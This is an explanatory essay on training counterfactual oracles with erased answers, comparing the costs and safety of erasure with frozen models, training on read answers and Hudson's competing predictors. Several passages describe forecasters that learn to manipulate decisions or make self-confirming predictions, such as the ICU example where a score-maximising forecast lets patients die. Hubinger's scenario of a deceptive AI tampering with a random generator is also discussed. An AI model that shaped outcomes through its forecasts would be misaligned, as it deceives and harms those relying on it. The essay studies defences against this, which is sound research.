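On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and two other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the cup covers only four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster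 who works with the AI company Preseen likens such successes to exhibition results. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) tested 12 models on past prediction-market questions, and all were less accurate than the market forecasts of the time.

Developers built these systems without erased answers, so an oracle could be roughly as accurate as a strong human forecaster before its first erasure, at least on questions that resolve within a few months.

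### Outcomes that leak into training

When a model practises on old questions, the known outcomes can leak. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If researchers put it to a model in 2025 as a resolved question, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another needed no forecasting for reasons like this. Search engines can also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and excluded everything after 2019, the results were still full of US politics, which the date became associated with only in 2021.

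Leaked answers damage training. Chandak and colleagues found the answer in the text of more than 40% of the questions they selected, and a model they trained on the unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting. The model learned more from 10,000 questions with all their filters applied than from 30,000 with only the leaks removed. An erased question cannot leak its outcome, because the outcome doesn't exist yet when the oracle answers. One erased label may therefore be worth several carelessly collected old ones.

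The supply of clean old questions is also limited. A model may have read about anything that happened before its training data end, so only later events are suitable. If the data end six months before the training run, no clean question can test a forecast more than six months past the end of the data. Showing the questions in chronological order, as Turtel and colleagues did, prevents the model from learning about later events before it predicts earlier ones. But Paleka and colleagues point out that this teaches the model to predict only a short way ahead, because it has just learned what happened up to the time of each question. Chandak and colleagues add that any fixed set of questions loses value as developers adopt newer models, which have read more recent data.

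Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding a model for matching a single outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome. Erased labels and old ones share this weakness. A sound forecast that a company has a 30% chance of failing looks bad if the company fails, and only many labels can correct that impression.

### How many erasures past data can replace

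Leaks, changes in the world and the narrow range of topics on prediction markets can all bias a model's forecasts, and more data of the same kind won't remove the bias. Suppose the bias is typically of size β. An average of n erased labels typically misses by σ/√n, where σ² is again the variance of the outcomes. However many old questions the past data contain, they are therefore worth about as much as

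n₀ = σ²/β²

erased labels. For companies with a 30% chance of failure, σ² is 0.21. If the bias is typically five percentage points, the past data are worth 84 labels.

An oracle that combines past data with m erased labels in the best proportion has an excess squared error of σ²/(n₀ + m). With ten erased labels, past data reduce the excess error from 0.021 to about 0.002. After a year, when the service has 275 erased labels, past data reduce the excess error by only about a quarter.

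The same substitution in the earlier cost formula gives

total cost ≈ εTc + (aσ²/ε) · ln(1 + εT/n₀)

for T questions, where c is the cost of an erasure and a is the cost of a unit of squared error. With a, c and σ² all set to 1, as before, the lowest-cost numbers of erasures are:

| Questions | Erasures without past data | Erasures with past data worth 84 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 0 |
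| 100,000 | 1,070 | 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,700 | 1,400 |

Past data can replace all the erasures in a short-lived service and well over half of them in a large one. With these constants, erasures become worthwhile once the number of questions exceeds 2n₀², or about 14,000, which takes 141 days in the running example. The table is calculated for a constant bias, and more erasures would be needed if the bias changed. It also includes only the value of greater accuracy.

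### What past records leave out

A service with no erasures couldn't find out whether its oracle had learned to make self-confirming predictions. Rubi and Johannes point out that historical data contain no cases in which the oracle's own prediction affected the outcome. An oracle trained on them might learn to predict either what would happen without its forecast or what will happen once people have read it, and it would earn the same scores in training either way.

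The two oracles would differ once the service began. Suppose they forecast whether the company will fail, when its chance of failure rises from 30% to 95% if people read a forecast of 95%. One oracle would answer 30%, and the other might answer 95%. If people read the 95% forecast, the company probably fails and the forecast looks excellent. If the forecast is erased, the company has a 70% chance of surviving, and the 30% forecast gives survival 14 times the probability that the 95% forecast does. A handful of such erasures would be enough to identify the oracle that answers 95%.

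Detecting large distortions therefore takes few outcomes. Small ones take hundreds, but they do less harm. The erasures must fall on questions where the answer can change events. If these make up one question in 100, the service will erase only one of them every 100 days at ε = 1%. It could erase them more often, as long as it sets the rate before the oracle answers, but these may be the questions people rely on most.

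For such questions, new records can no longer replace erasures once the service opens. Share prices will then partly reflect the oracle's published forecasts, so a successor trained on those prices will learn from data that the first oracle influenced. New rainfall records don't have this problem, because the forecasts don't affect rainfall.

A good forecaster also may not automatically be a good counterfactual oracle, because every answer from such an oracle is a conditional forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the article still considered AI systems worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. Researchers are now studying the problem in Freeciv, a strategy game that they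 can replay from a saved position with a single change. Developers could use a game like this to compare what happens when players see a forecast with what happens when they don't. This would give them many labels without affecting customers, though an oracle might not apply what it learned in a game to real companies.

The service could also get new labels by having the oracle answer practice questions, which no customer has asked, and hiding every answer. Han and colleagues generate questions in this way for their next-day system. They say that no earlier system had combined real outcomes, web searches during training and a continuous supply of live questions. Practice questions would keep the oracle up to date and require little beyond measuring outcomes. But they are not a random sample of what customers ask, and an oracle that could recognise them might behave differently when the question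 was real. Christiano's guarantee against this applies only when a random draw selects the training cases after the system has answered.

### Rare consultations and shared labels

Christiano expected a capable system to need very few direct observations. In his related scheme, an autonomous system, such as one that trades assets, often needs a person's judgement. Each time, it flips a biased coin. A person receives the relevant details and gives feedback only if the coin comes up heads, which has a probability of 0.001%, and the feedback may come long after the decision. Whether the coin comes up heads or tails, the system predicts what the person would say after heads and uses that prediction in its decision.

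The person therefore handles about one request in 100,000. Christiano thought this could be enough because a sophisticated system can use other information about people. If it has heard somebody ask for care with some boxes, it can predict an objection to any plan that involves dropping them, without a collection of examples of dropped boxes. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he suggested that a sophisticated learner under such a scheme would need about as much data as one that used no labels. He kept the probability above zero because the system still needs some contact with its overseers, and because people who are never consulted may forget how to do the job. He conceded that a weak system may need to consult its overseers regularly to predict them well.

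The formula for past data shows roughly how much the predictor's strength matters. If an oracle's bias on the 30% companies is typically one percentage point, its existing knowledge is worth 2,100 labels. With the same cost constants as in the table, erasures would become worthwhile only after 8.8 million questions, or about 240 years at 100 a day. If the bias is ten points, its knowledge is worth 21 labels, and erasures would become worthwhile after about 880 questions, or nine days.

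Still, an erasure rate that suits the prediction of human judgements may be too low for forecasts of events. Christiano noted that his predictor never has to exceed human ability, and that people constantly reveal what they would approve of. But people don't know in advance whether a company will fail, and customers may want forecasts that are better than any person's, which the oracle needs actual outcomes to learn to make.

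Sharing labels reduces how often each system needs to consult a person. Suppose 10,000 similar systems each make 1,000 decisions a day and consult a person on 0.001% of them. Each system consults a person about once every 100 days, but together they get 100 responses a day, and every system can learn from all of them. Christiano thought this could make the cost per system very low, even for weak systems that need to consult people regularly.

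Oracles could share labels in the same way. If ten services each ask 100 different questions a day at ε = 1%, they collect ten labels a day between them. Each would then have 1,000 labels after 190 days instead of 1,090. They would need the kind of shared draw described earlier to prevent one service's published forecasts from affecting the outcomes of another's erased questions. If they all asked the same questions and shared the draw, they would gain nothing, because all ten would get the same label from each outcome.

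Christiano describes another limit in Arbital's *Efficient feedback*. When many answers are possible, a person's rating of one system's answer may be little help in rating another's. If an oracle's essay on how to improve a hospital receives seven points out of ten, an oracle that wrote a different essay cannot use that rating directly. An observed profit or share price, by contrast, can be used to score any number of forecasts. Systems that interact with the world may also put themselves in different situations and so need different data. Christiano suggests training a second model to predict people's ratings, asking for feedback where it will be most informative, and learning from unlabelled data. Of these, the second model would save the most human work, but an oracle trained against it could learn to exploit its mistakes.

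### Several questions in one erasure

The joint reward described earlier provides labels for m questions from a single erasure. If the questions are related, however, the labels partly repeat one another. Suppose the error on each label has variance σ² and the errors on any two have correlation ρ. The average of the m errors then has variance

σ² · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m

An average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n, so the m labels are worth

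m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones:

| Questions per erasure | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At ρ = 0.3, 20 questions therefore count as about three, and no number of questions can count as more than 1/ρ, or 3.3.

Correlations of this size are plausible. Paleka and colleagues discuss a set of questions, written in September 2024, about US policy in 2025. Many of the outcomes depended on who won the presidential election. Suppose each policy has a 77% chance of being adopted if one party wins and a 23% chance if the other does, both parties are equally likely to win, and nothing else connects the policies. The outcomes for any two policies then have a correlation of about 0.3. An oracle that expected the wrong party to win would be wrong about most of the policies at once, and 20 labels would mostly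 reflect the result of one election.

Grouping questions does not produce more labels by itself. If the service sorted its 100 daily questions into five groups of 20 and kept ε at 1%, it would lose as many answers as before and still collect 365 labels a year on average, but those labels would come from only about 18 erasures. At ρ = 0.3, they would be about as informative as 54 independent labels.

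Grouping does help when an erasure would close the whole topic anyway. The supplier and its four main customers again serve as an example, with one question a week about each company and a delay of 13 weeks. If the service treats all five companies as one topic but erases a single answer, it loses about 65 answers over the quarter and gets one label. If it asks the five questions together and erases all five answers, it loses the same 65 answers but gets five labels, which carry as much information as 2.3 independent labels at ρ = 0.3. Five labels from companies in unrelated industries would provide more information, but the service could erase those answers separately without closing the other topics, because the companies' forecasts would reveal little about one another.

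## Do the costs make the design uncompetitive?

A safe design achieves little if it isn't practical to use. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) gave the example of doing nothing, which can't directly cause a catastrophe but doesn't reduce the danger from anybody else's AI either. He therefore judged proposals on two kinds of competitiveness as well as on safety. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could carry out the training without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system could do the work people want advanced AI to do.

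Scarce and late labels mainly threaten an oracle's training competitiveness, while lost answers threaten its performance competitiveness. Hubinger thought reinforcement learning in the real world might be far less competitive than simple language modelling, because the system has to collect data through its own behaviour and learns little from each example. An oracle trained with erasure also needs labels on its own answers, but it learns much more from each label than a reinforcement learner does from each reward. Hubinger added that the expense wouldn't matter if language modelling couldn't do the job. The drawbacks of erasure likewise count against it only if a design that reduces them provides forecasts that are as useful and as safe.

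If an oracle had to learn everything from erased answers, its developer would lose almost any lead. At ε = 1%, the service with 100 questions a day needs 1,090 days to collect 1,000 labels, while a rival that learns from every answer needs 100 days. But the developer can start from the same pre-trained model as its rivals, open the service on the same day, and use erasures to correct the model afterwards. It then keeps its lead, though the slow labels make its model somewhat less accurate.

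### Christiano's argument and a cheaper scheme

Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein called erasure training expensive and time-consuming. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano was more hopeful, but he was considering a different question, whether the cost of labels would rule out supervised learning as a way to control very powerful systems. He argued that if an extremely robust scheme works and isn't too expensive, people will find a workable, affordable scheme, whether or not it is the same one. He expected most applications to need much less than the full procedure. For example, he would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose their training cases.

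Both views can be correct, since a scheme can cost much more than training on old data and still be affordable. But Christiano's argument holds only if the robust scheme is affordable. He was thinking largely of human ratings, which a capable system can often predict from other evidence and which people can supply whenever they choose. Nobody can supply the outcome of a ten-year forecast early. A cheaper scheme must also be as safe as the robust one, and its safety is harder to check than its accuracy.

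In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) examined a scheme in which developers would give up almost nothing. They would prompt a language model with observations from the world they want it to predict, and could specify a world in which nobody reads its prediction. They would not need to erase any answers, so users would lose none. However, people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange had happened, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI. Hubinger and colleagues therefore preferred to specify a world in which people commit in advance to ignoring the prediction if a random number generator produces a certain result, and it produces that result. They noted that this is closely related to a counterfactual oracle.

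They were still pessimistic. On seeing an instruction to ignore the prediction, the model might infer that a deceptive AI had tampered with the generator. This inference becomes more plausible as the instruction becomes rarer. Suppose the model initially assigns a one-in-a-million chance to tampering, and tampering always produces the instruction. If an honest generator gives the instruction 1% of the time, seeing it raises the chance of tampering to about one in 10,000. If an honest generator gives it 0.001% of the time, the chance rises to about 9%. Real erasures would help, because the oracle would train on what happened after them.

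Hubinger and colleagues considered other AI systems a more serious problem. Even if people ignore one model's answer, other models may predict that answer, and people may read those predictions. The researchers concluded that the model probably has to predict a world with no powerful AI. Such a forecast might contain useful research, but its chip prices would be of little use to a chip buyer. Real erasures don't remove the problem of other AI systems either, as the example of two companies with separate oracles showed. Because this objection is about whether the design works, no amount of spending on labels would answer it.

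Hubinger and colleagues were fairly optimistic about the cost of predictive models in general. In January 2023, the most capable AI systems were language models that seemed to work as predictors, and developers spent most of their computing power on training them to predict text. They expected careful prompting to add some overhead, but probably not an extreme amount. Their evidence on forecasting was weak, since the models they cited did decidedly worse than the combined forecasts of human experts. The best AI forecasters, which don't use erasures, have since almost caught up with professionals. An erasure scheme can start from one of these models, but this gives it no advantage because all competing designs can do the same.

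### Three rivals

A company that wants forecasts without erasures has at least three options. It can train its model on every answer that people read, use a model that it trained only on past data and then froze, or make two predictors compete for accuracy. For the service with 100 questions a day and a 90-day delay, the designs compare as follows after a year:

| Design | Labels | Wait for first label | Lost answers | Where self-confirming predictions can arise |
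|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure at ε = 1% | 275 | about 90 days | 365, plus those on closed topics | Through other oracles and leaked answers |
| Training on every read answer | 27,500 | 90 days | None | On every question where the answer affects the outcome |
| Frozen model | None after launch | None | None | Wherever the model learned to allow for its own influence |
| Competing predictors | 27,500 | 90 days | None | Through reactions that the predictors were not asked about |

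Training on every answer that people read provides 100 times as many labels as erasure does, but the forecasts can affect those labels. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the forecast with the highest expected score generally doesn't match what the forecaster believes. Ordinary training adjusts each forecast towards the observed outcome as if the forecast had not influenced it, rather than searching directly for the highest-scoring forecast. Treutlein and Hudson argue in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that such training leads to fixed points, forecasts that are accurate once people have read them.

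An oracle that settles at a fixed point can look very good to customers. The simulated company earns 10 if nobody reads a forecast. An oracle that trains on read answers settles at the self-confirming forecast of 17.5, and the company then earns 17.5. The counterfactual oracle answers 10, and the company earns 13. Customers who compare the two records will see that the first oracle is always right and the second misses by 3. The erasure scheme can therefore lose customers on questions where the forecast influences the outcome, because its answers leave out that influence.

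Training on answers that people read does not always produce accurate forecasts. Armstrong's learner of this kind settled on forecasts with large errors. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. When the forecast is above 70%, these patients get extra care, most survive, and training lowers the forecast. Once it falls below 70%, they lose the extra care, most die, and training raises it again, so the forecast never settles.

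A forecaster that maximised its expected score would do even more harm. It would answer exactly 70%, so these patients would never get extra care and 90% of them would die. Under the quadratic rule, this answer has an expected score of −0.13, while any answer above 70% scores below −0.41. Hudson lists several ways training could produce such a forecaster. A model might learn to search for high-scoring answers, or developers might train several versions and keep the one with the best score. In the example of the company with a 30% chance of failing, they would keep the version whose 95% forecast ruins the company.

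An erasure scheme would lead to the right treatment here, but the erasures would cause some deaths. After an erasure, these patients would get no extra care, so the oracle would learn to forecast 90%, and doctors who read that forecast would provide the care. Each erasure, however, would raise one patient's risk of death from 20% to 90%. Among 1,000 such patients, an erasure rate of 1% would cause about seven additional deaths. A hospital could reduce this number by letting doctors use their own judgement after an erasure, but it would probably prefer a design that never withholds a forecast.

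A frozen model withholds no predictions and needs no labels after launch. Its weakness is that past data don't determine how it will treat its own influence. Hubinger and colleagues add that the data include examples of people and older models reasoning about the effects of forecasts, and the new model could learn to reason the same way. They also consider asking a model only about times before it existed, which its answers can't affect, but that would rule out forecasting.

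A frozen model also becomes outdated. In the earlier model of drift, an oracle at ε = 1% has an excess squared error of 0.127. A frozen model that started with no excess error would reach the same level after 127 days and twice that level after 254. A frozen model that can search the news would stay accurate for longer, because it can learn about some changes without labels. The company could also retrain the model regularly, but on influential questions this gradually turns it into a model that trains on answers people have read.

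Another approach changes the score instead of the data. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate events in his model of yes-or-no forecasts. Hudson's approach also changes the score but uses more than one predictor.

### How competition removes the reward for influence

Hudson starts from the fact that a forecast usually affects events through what somebody does after reading it. The decision maker can therefore ask for a separate forecast for each possible action. With two predictors, the method works as follows:

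1. The decision maker lists the available actions, for instance giving a patient extra care or not.
2. Each predictor states how likely every outcome is under each action.
3. For each action, the decision maker considers only the more favourable of the two forecasts, then takes the action that looks best.
4. Once the outcome is known, each predictor receives its own accuracy score for the chosen action minus the other predictor's score.

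If s is a proper scoring rule, a is the chosen action, and p₁ and p₂ are the two sets of forecasts, the first predictor receives

S₁ = s(p₁ under a, outcome) − s(p₂ under a, outcome)

and the second receives the negative of that amount. With more predictors, each one's score is compared with the average of the others'. If a predictor steers the decision maker towards an action with a more predictable outcome, both predictors become more accurate and the difference between them stays the same. Once the action is fixed, a predictor can't change its rival's score, so it does best by reporting what it believes.

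An example that Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm shows why one predictor is not enough. One action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it is honest, the decision maker takes the better action, and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the better action has only a 20% chance of success, the decision maker takes the worse one, so nobody discovers the lie. The expected score rises to −0.56 because the outcome of the worse action is easier to predict.

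Now suppose a second predictor honestly gives the better action a 50% chance. The decision maker uses the more favourable forecast, so it takes the better action. The liar's expected score is then about 0.22 lower than the honest predictor's. If both predictors lie, the decision maker takes the worse action and both score zero, but either one can gain 0.22 by telling the truth. Hudson proves that with two or more predictors who have the same information, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. He also proves that among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

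An older solution, by Chen and colleagues, requires the decision maker to choose at random, with some chance of every action, including terrible ones. Hudson objects that in machine learning, "arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data". By analogy, the objection also applies to erasure. Collecting 1,000 labels takes 100,000 questions on average at ε = 1%, and 100 million at ε = 0.001%. However, a decision maker has to keep the chance of a terrible action tiny, whereas an erasure usually only withholds a forecast, so the service can often use a larger ε.

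Hudson tested competition in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually chose the actions that looked best given the forecasts. Hudson deliberately made manipulation easy to learn by having the training account for how each forecast changed the decision.

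With no safeguard, the model became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose briefly and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy increased on both measures, and the decision maker's results kept improving and ended up better. The differences from the model with no safeguard were statistically significant. The findings were similar whether a model competed against an identical copy of itself or a slightly different version.

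In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. He trained them further, either by having them compete or by ignoring the effect of their forecasts on decisions, which he likens to training only on historical data. Competition between slightly different versions of a model removed the manipulation faster and more completely than the historical method, and the decision maker did better as a result. Competition between identical copies worked about as well as the historical method. This is some evidence that plenty of data unaffected by forecasts may not be the best way to correct a model that has already learned to manipulate. But Hudson did not test erasure, and the environment was no more realistic than the simulation with 26 fictional companies.

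Competition takes little extra compute to train. In his Manifund project report, *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, Hudson explains that he avoided training a second model by using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Switching off two random selections of parts makes one model give two slightly different forecasts. Every question yields a label for the chosen action, and everyone who asks gets an answer. For a hospital or a lender with a few clear options, competition therefore looks better than erasure on both kinds of competitiveness.

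One of its two weaknesses is that the proofs assume the predictors have the same information. If one predictor knows more than the other about a particular action, it may gain by steering the decision maker towards that action. Hudson worked on this problem at length and came to doubt that it can be solved without unrealistic assumptions. The problem may be small in practice, because two versions of the same model have the same information, and differences in information had no effect in his experiments.

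The other weakness, which matters more for published forecasts, is that predictors can still gain from influencing anything the list of actions leaves open. In Hudson's example, a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, so a predictor could still influence which meal the diner orders. More detailed actions reduce this problem, and Hudson shows that the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. But when a newspaper publishes a company's chance of failure, thousands of lenders, suppliers and customers react. No single decision maker can list their possible reactions and choose among them, whereas an erasure hides the forecast from everyone who would react.

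### One year in three uses

How much erasure costs in practice depends mostly on the number of questions and the delay. The table covers one year of three services:

| Use | Answers | Erasures | Labels with erasure | Labels if every answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 next-day demand forecasts a day, ε = 0.1% | 3.65 million | 3,650 | about 3,650 | about 3.65 million |
| 100 quarterly company forecasts a day, ε = 1% | 36,500 | 365 | about 275 | about 27,500 |
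| One ten-year policy forecast a week, ε = 5% | 52 | two or three | none | none |

Suppose a supermarket chain forecasts the next day's demand for each product every evening. At ε = 0.1%, it loses ten of its 10,000 daily forecasts and can use last week's sales figures instead. If a missing forecast costs $5 in waste or lost sales, the whole scheme costs about $18,000 a year. Topics reopen after a day, so closures hardly matter. If errors and erasures cost the same, the best ε for this many questions is about 0.2%, and using half of that raises the total cost by only about a quarter.

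Even 3,650 labels are not many if the products have little in common. Split across 1,000 unrelated groups of products, they come to fewer than four per group, while a rival that learned from every answer would have about 3,650 per group. Erasing 1% of forecasts instead would give the chain about 36 labels per group, at ten times the cost.

Before adopting erasure, though, the chain should check whether its forecasts affect the outcomes. If it can measure what customers wanted, the forecasts don't affect the outcomes, so erasure has no benefit and the chain can train on all 3.65 million answers without it. But if it measures sales, a low forecast can make itself come true. A shop that expects to sell 20 loaves may stock only 20, so it sells 20 even if 30 customers want one. After an erasure, the shop could order generously, and the label would show the full demand.

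The same test can reduce the number of answers a service has to erase. If forecasts affect outcomes for only ten of its 100 questions a day, the service can train on the other 90 without hiding any answers. At ε = 1%, it then erases about 37 answers a year instead of 365, and it still collects about 24,800 labels from the harmless questions. Somebody other than the oracle has to decide which questions are harmless, which is easy for weather forecasts but not for share prices or company failures. Each question wrongly judged harmless brings back a reward for influence.

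The quarterly company forecasts are a closer case. Suppose the companies fall into 26 unrelated groups, each with a 30% chance of failure, and the oracle starts with past data worth 84 labels per group. After a year of erasures, it has about 11 new labels per group and an excess squared error of about 0.0022. A rival that learned from every answer would have about 1,060 new labels per group and an excess error of about 0.0002, assuming the forecasts didn't affect the outcomes. The difference of 0.002 is about a sixth of the gap between OpenAI's o1 and the model that Turtel and colleagues trained. So having few labels wouldn't make this oracle uncompetitive, provided its past data are that good.

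Lost answers are a bigger problem. In the loan example, erasures cost the lender about $26 per application if each topic comes up only once a quarter, but roughly $300 if it comes up every week, because the lender then loses about 12% of its answers to closed topics. A rival without erasures would not impose this loss. The lender also gains little from the erasures, because they mostly protect the companies that a self-confirming forecast could ruin. Competition for customers would thus favour the rival even where the erasure scheme does less harm overall.

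Ten-year policy forecasts are the hardest case. A ministry that asks one question a week at ε = 5% loses an average of two or three answers in the first year, with a 7% chance of losing none. It receives no labels for ten years. By then it has erased about 26 answers, and their outcomes start to arrive at two or three a year. Each erasure also closes a topic for a decade, so if the ministry has 52 topics and returns to each one every year, about a third of them will eventually be closed at any given time.

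Yet erasure does not put the ministry behind its rivals in training during that decade. Even a design that learns from every answer must wait for outcomes to score its ten-year forecasts, and until the first ones arrive, no design can learn more from those forecasts than a frozen model can. Meanwhile, the ministry loses answers to erasure and gets no training in return. This is unfortunate because erasure is meant for influential questions like these, where a forecast of what a policy will achieve can easily determine whether a government adopts it.
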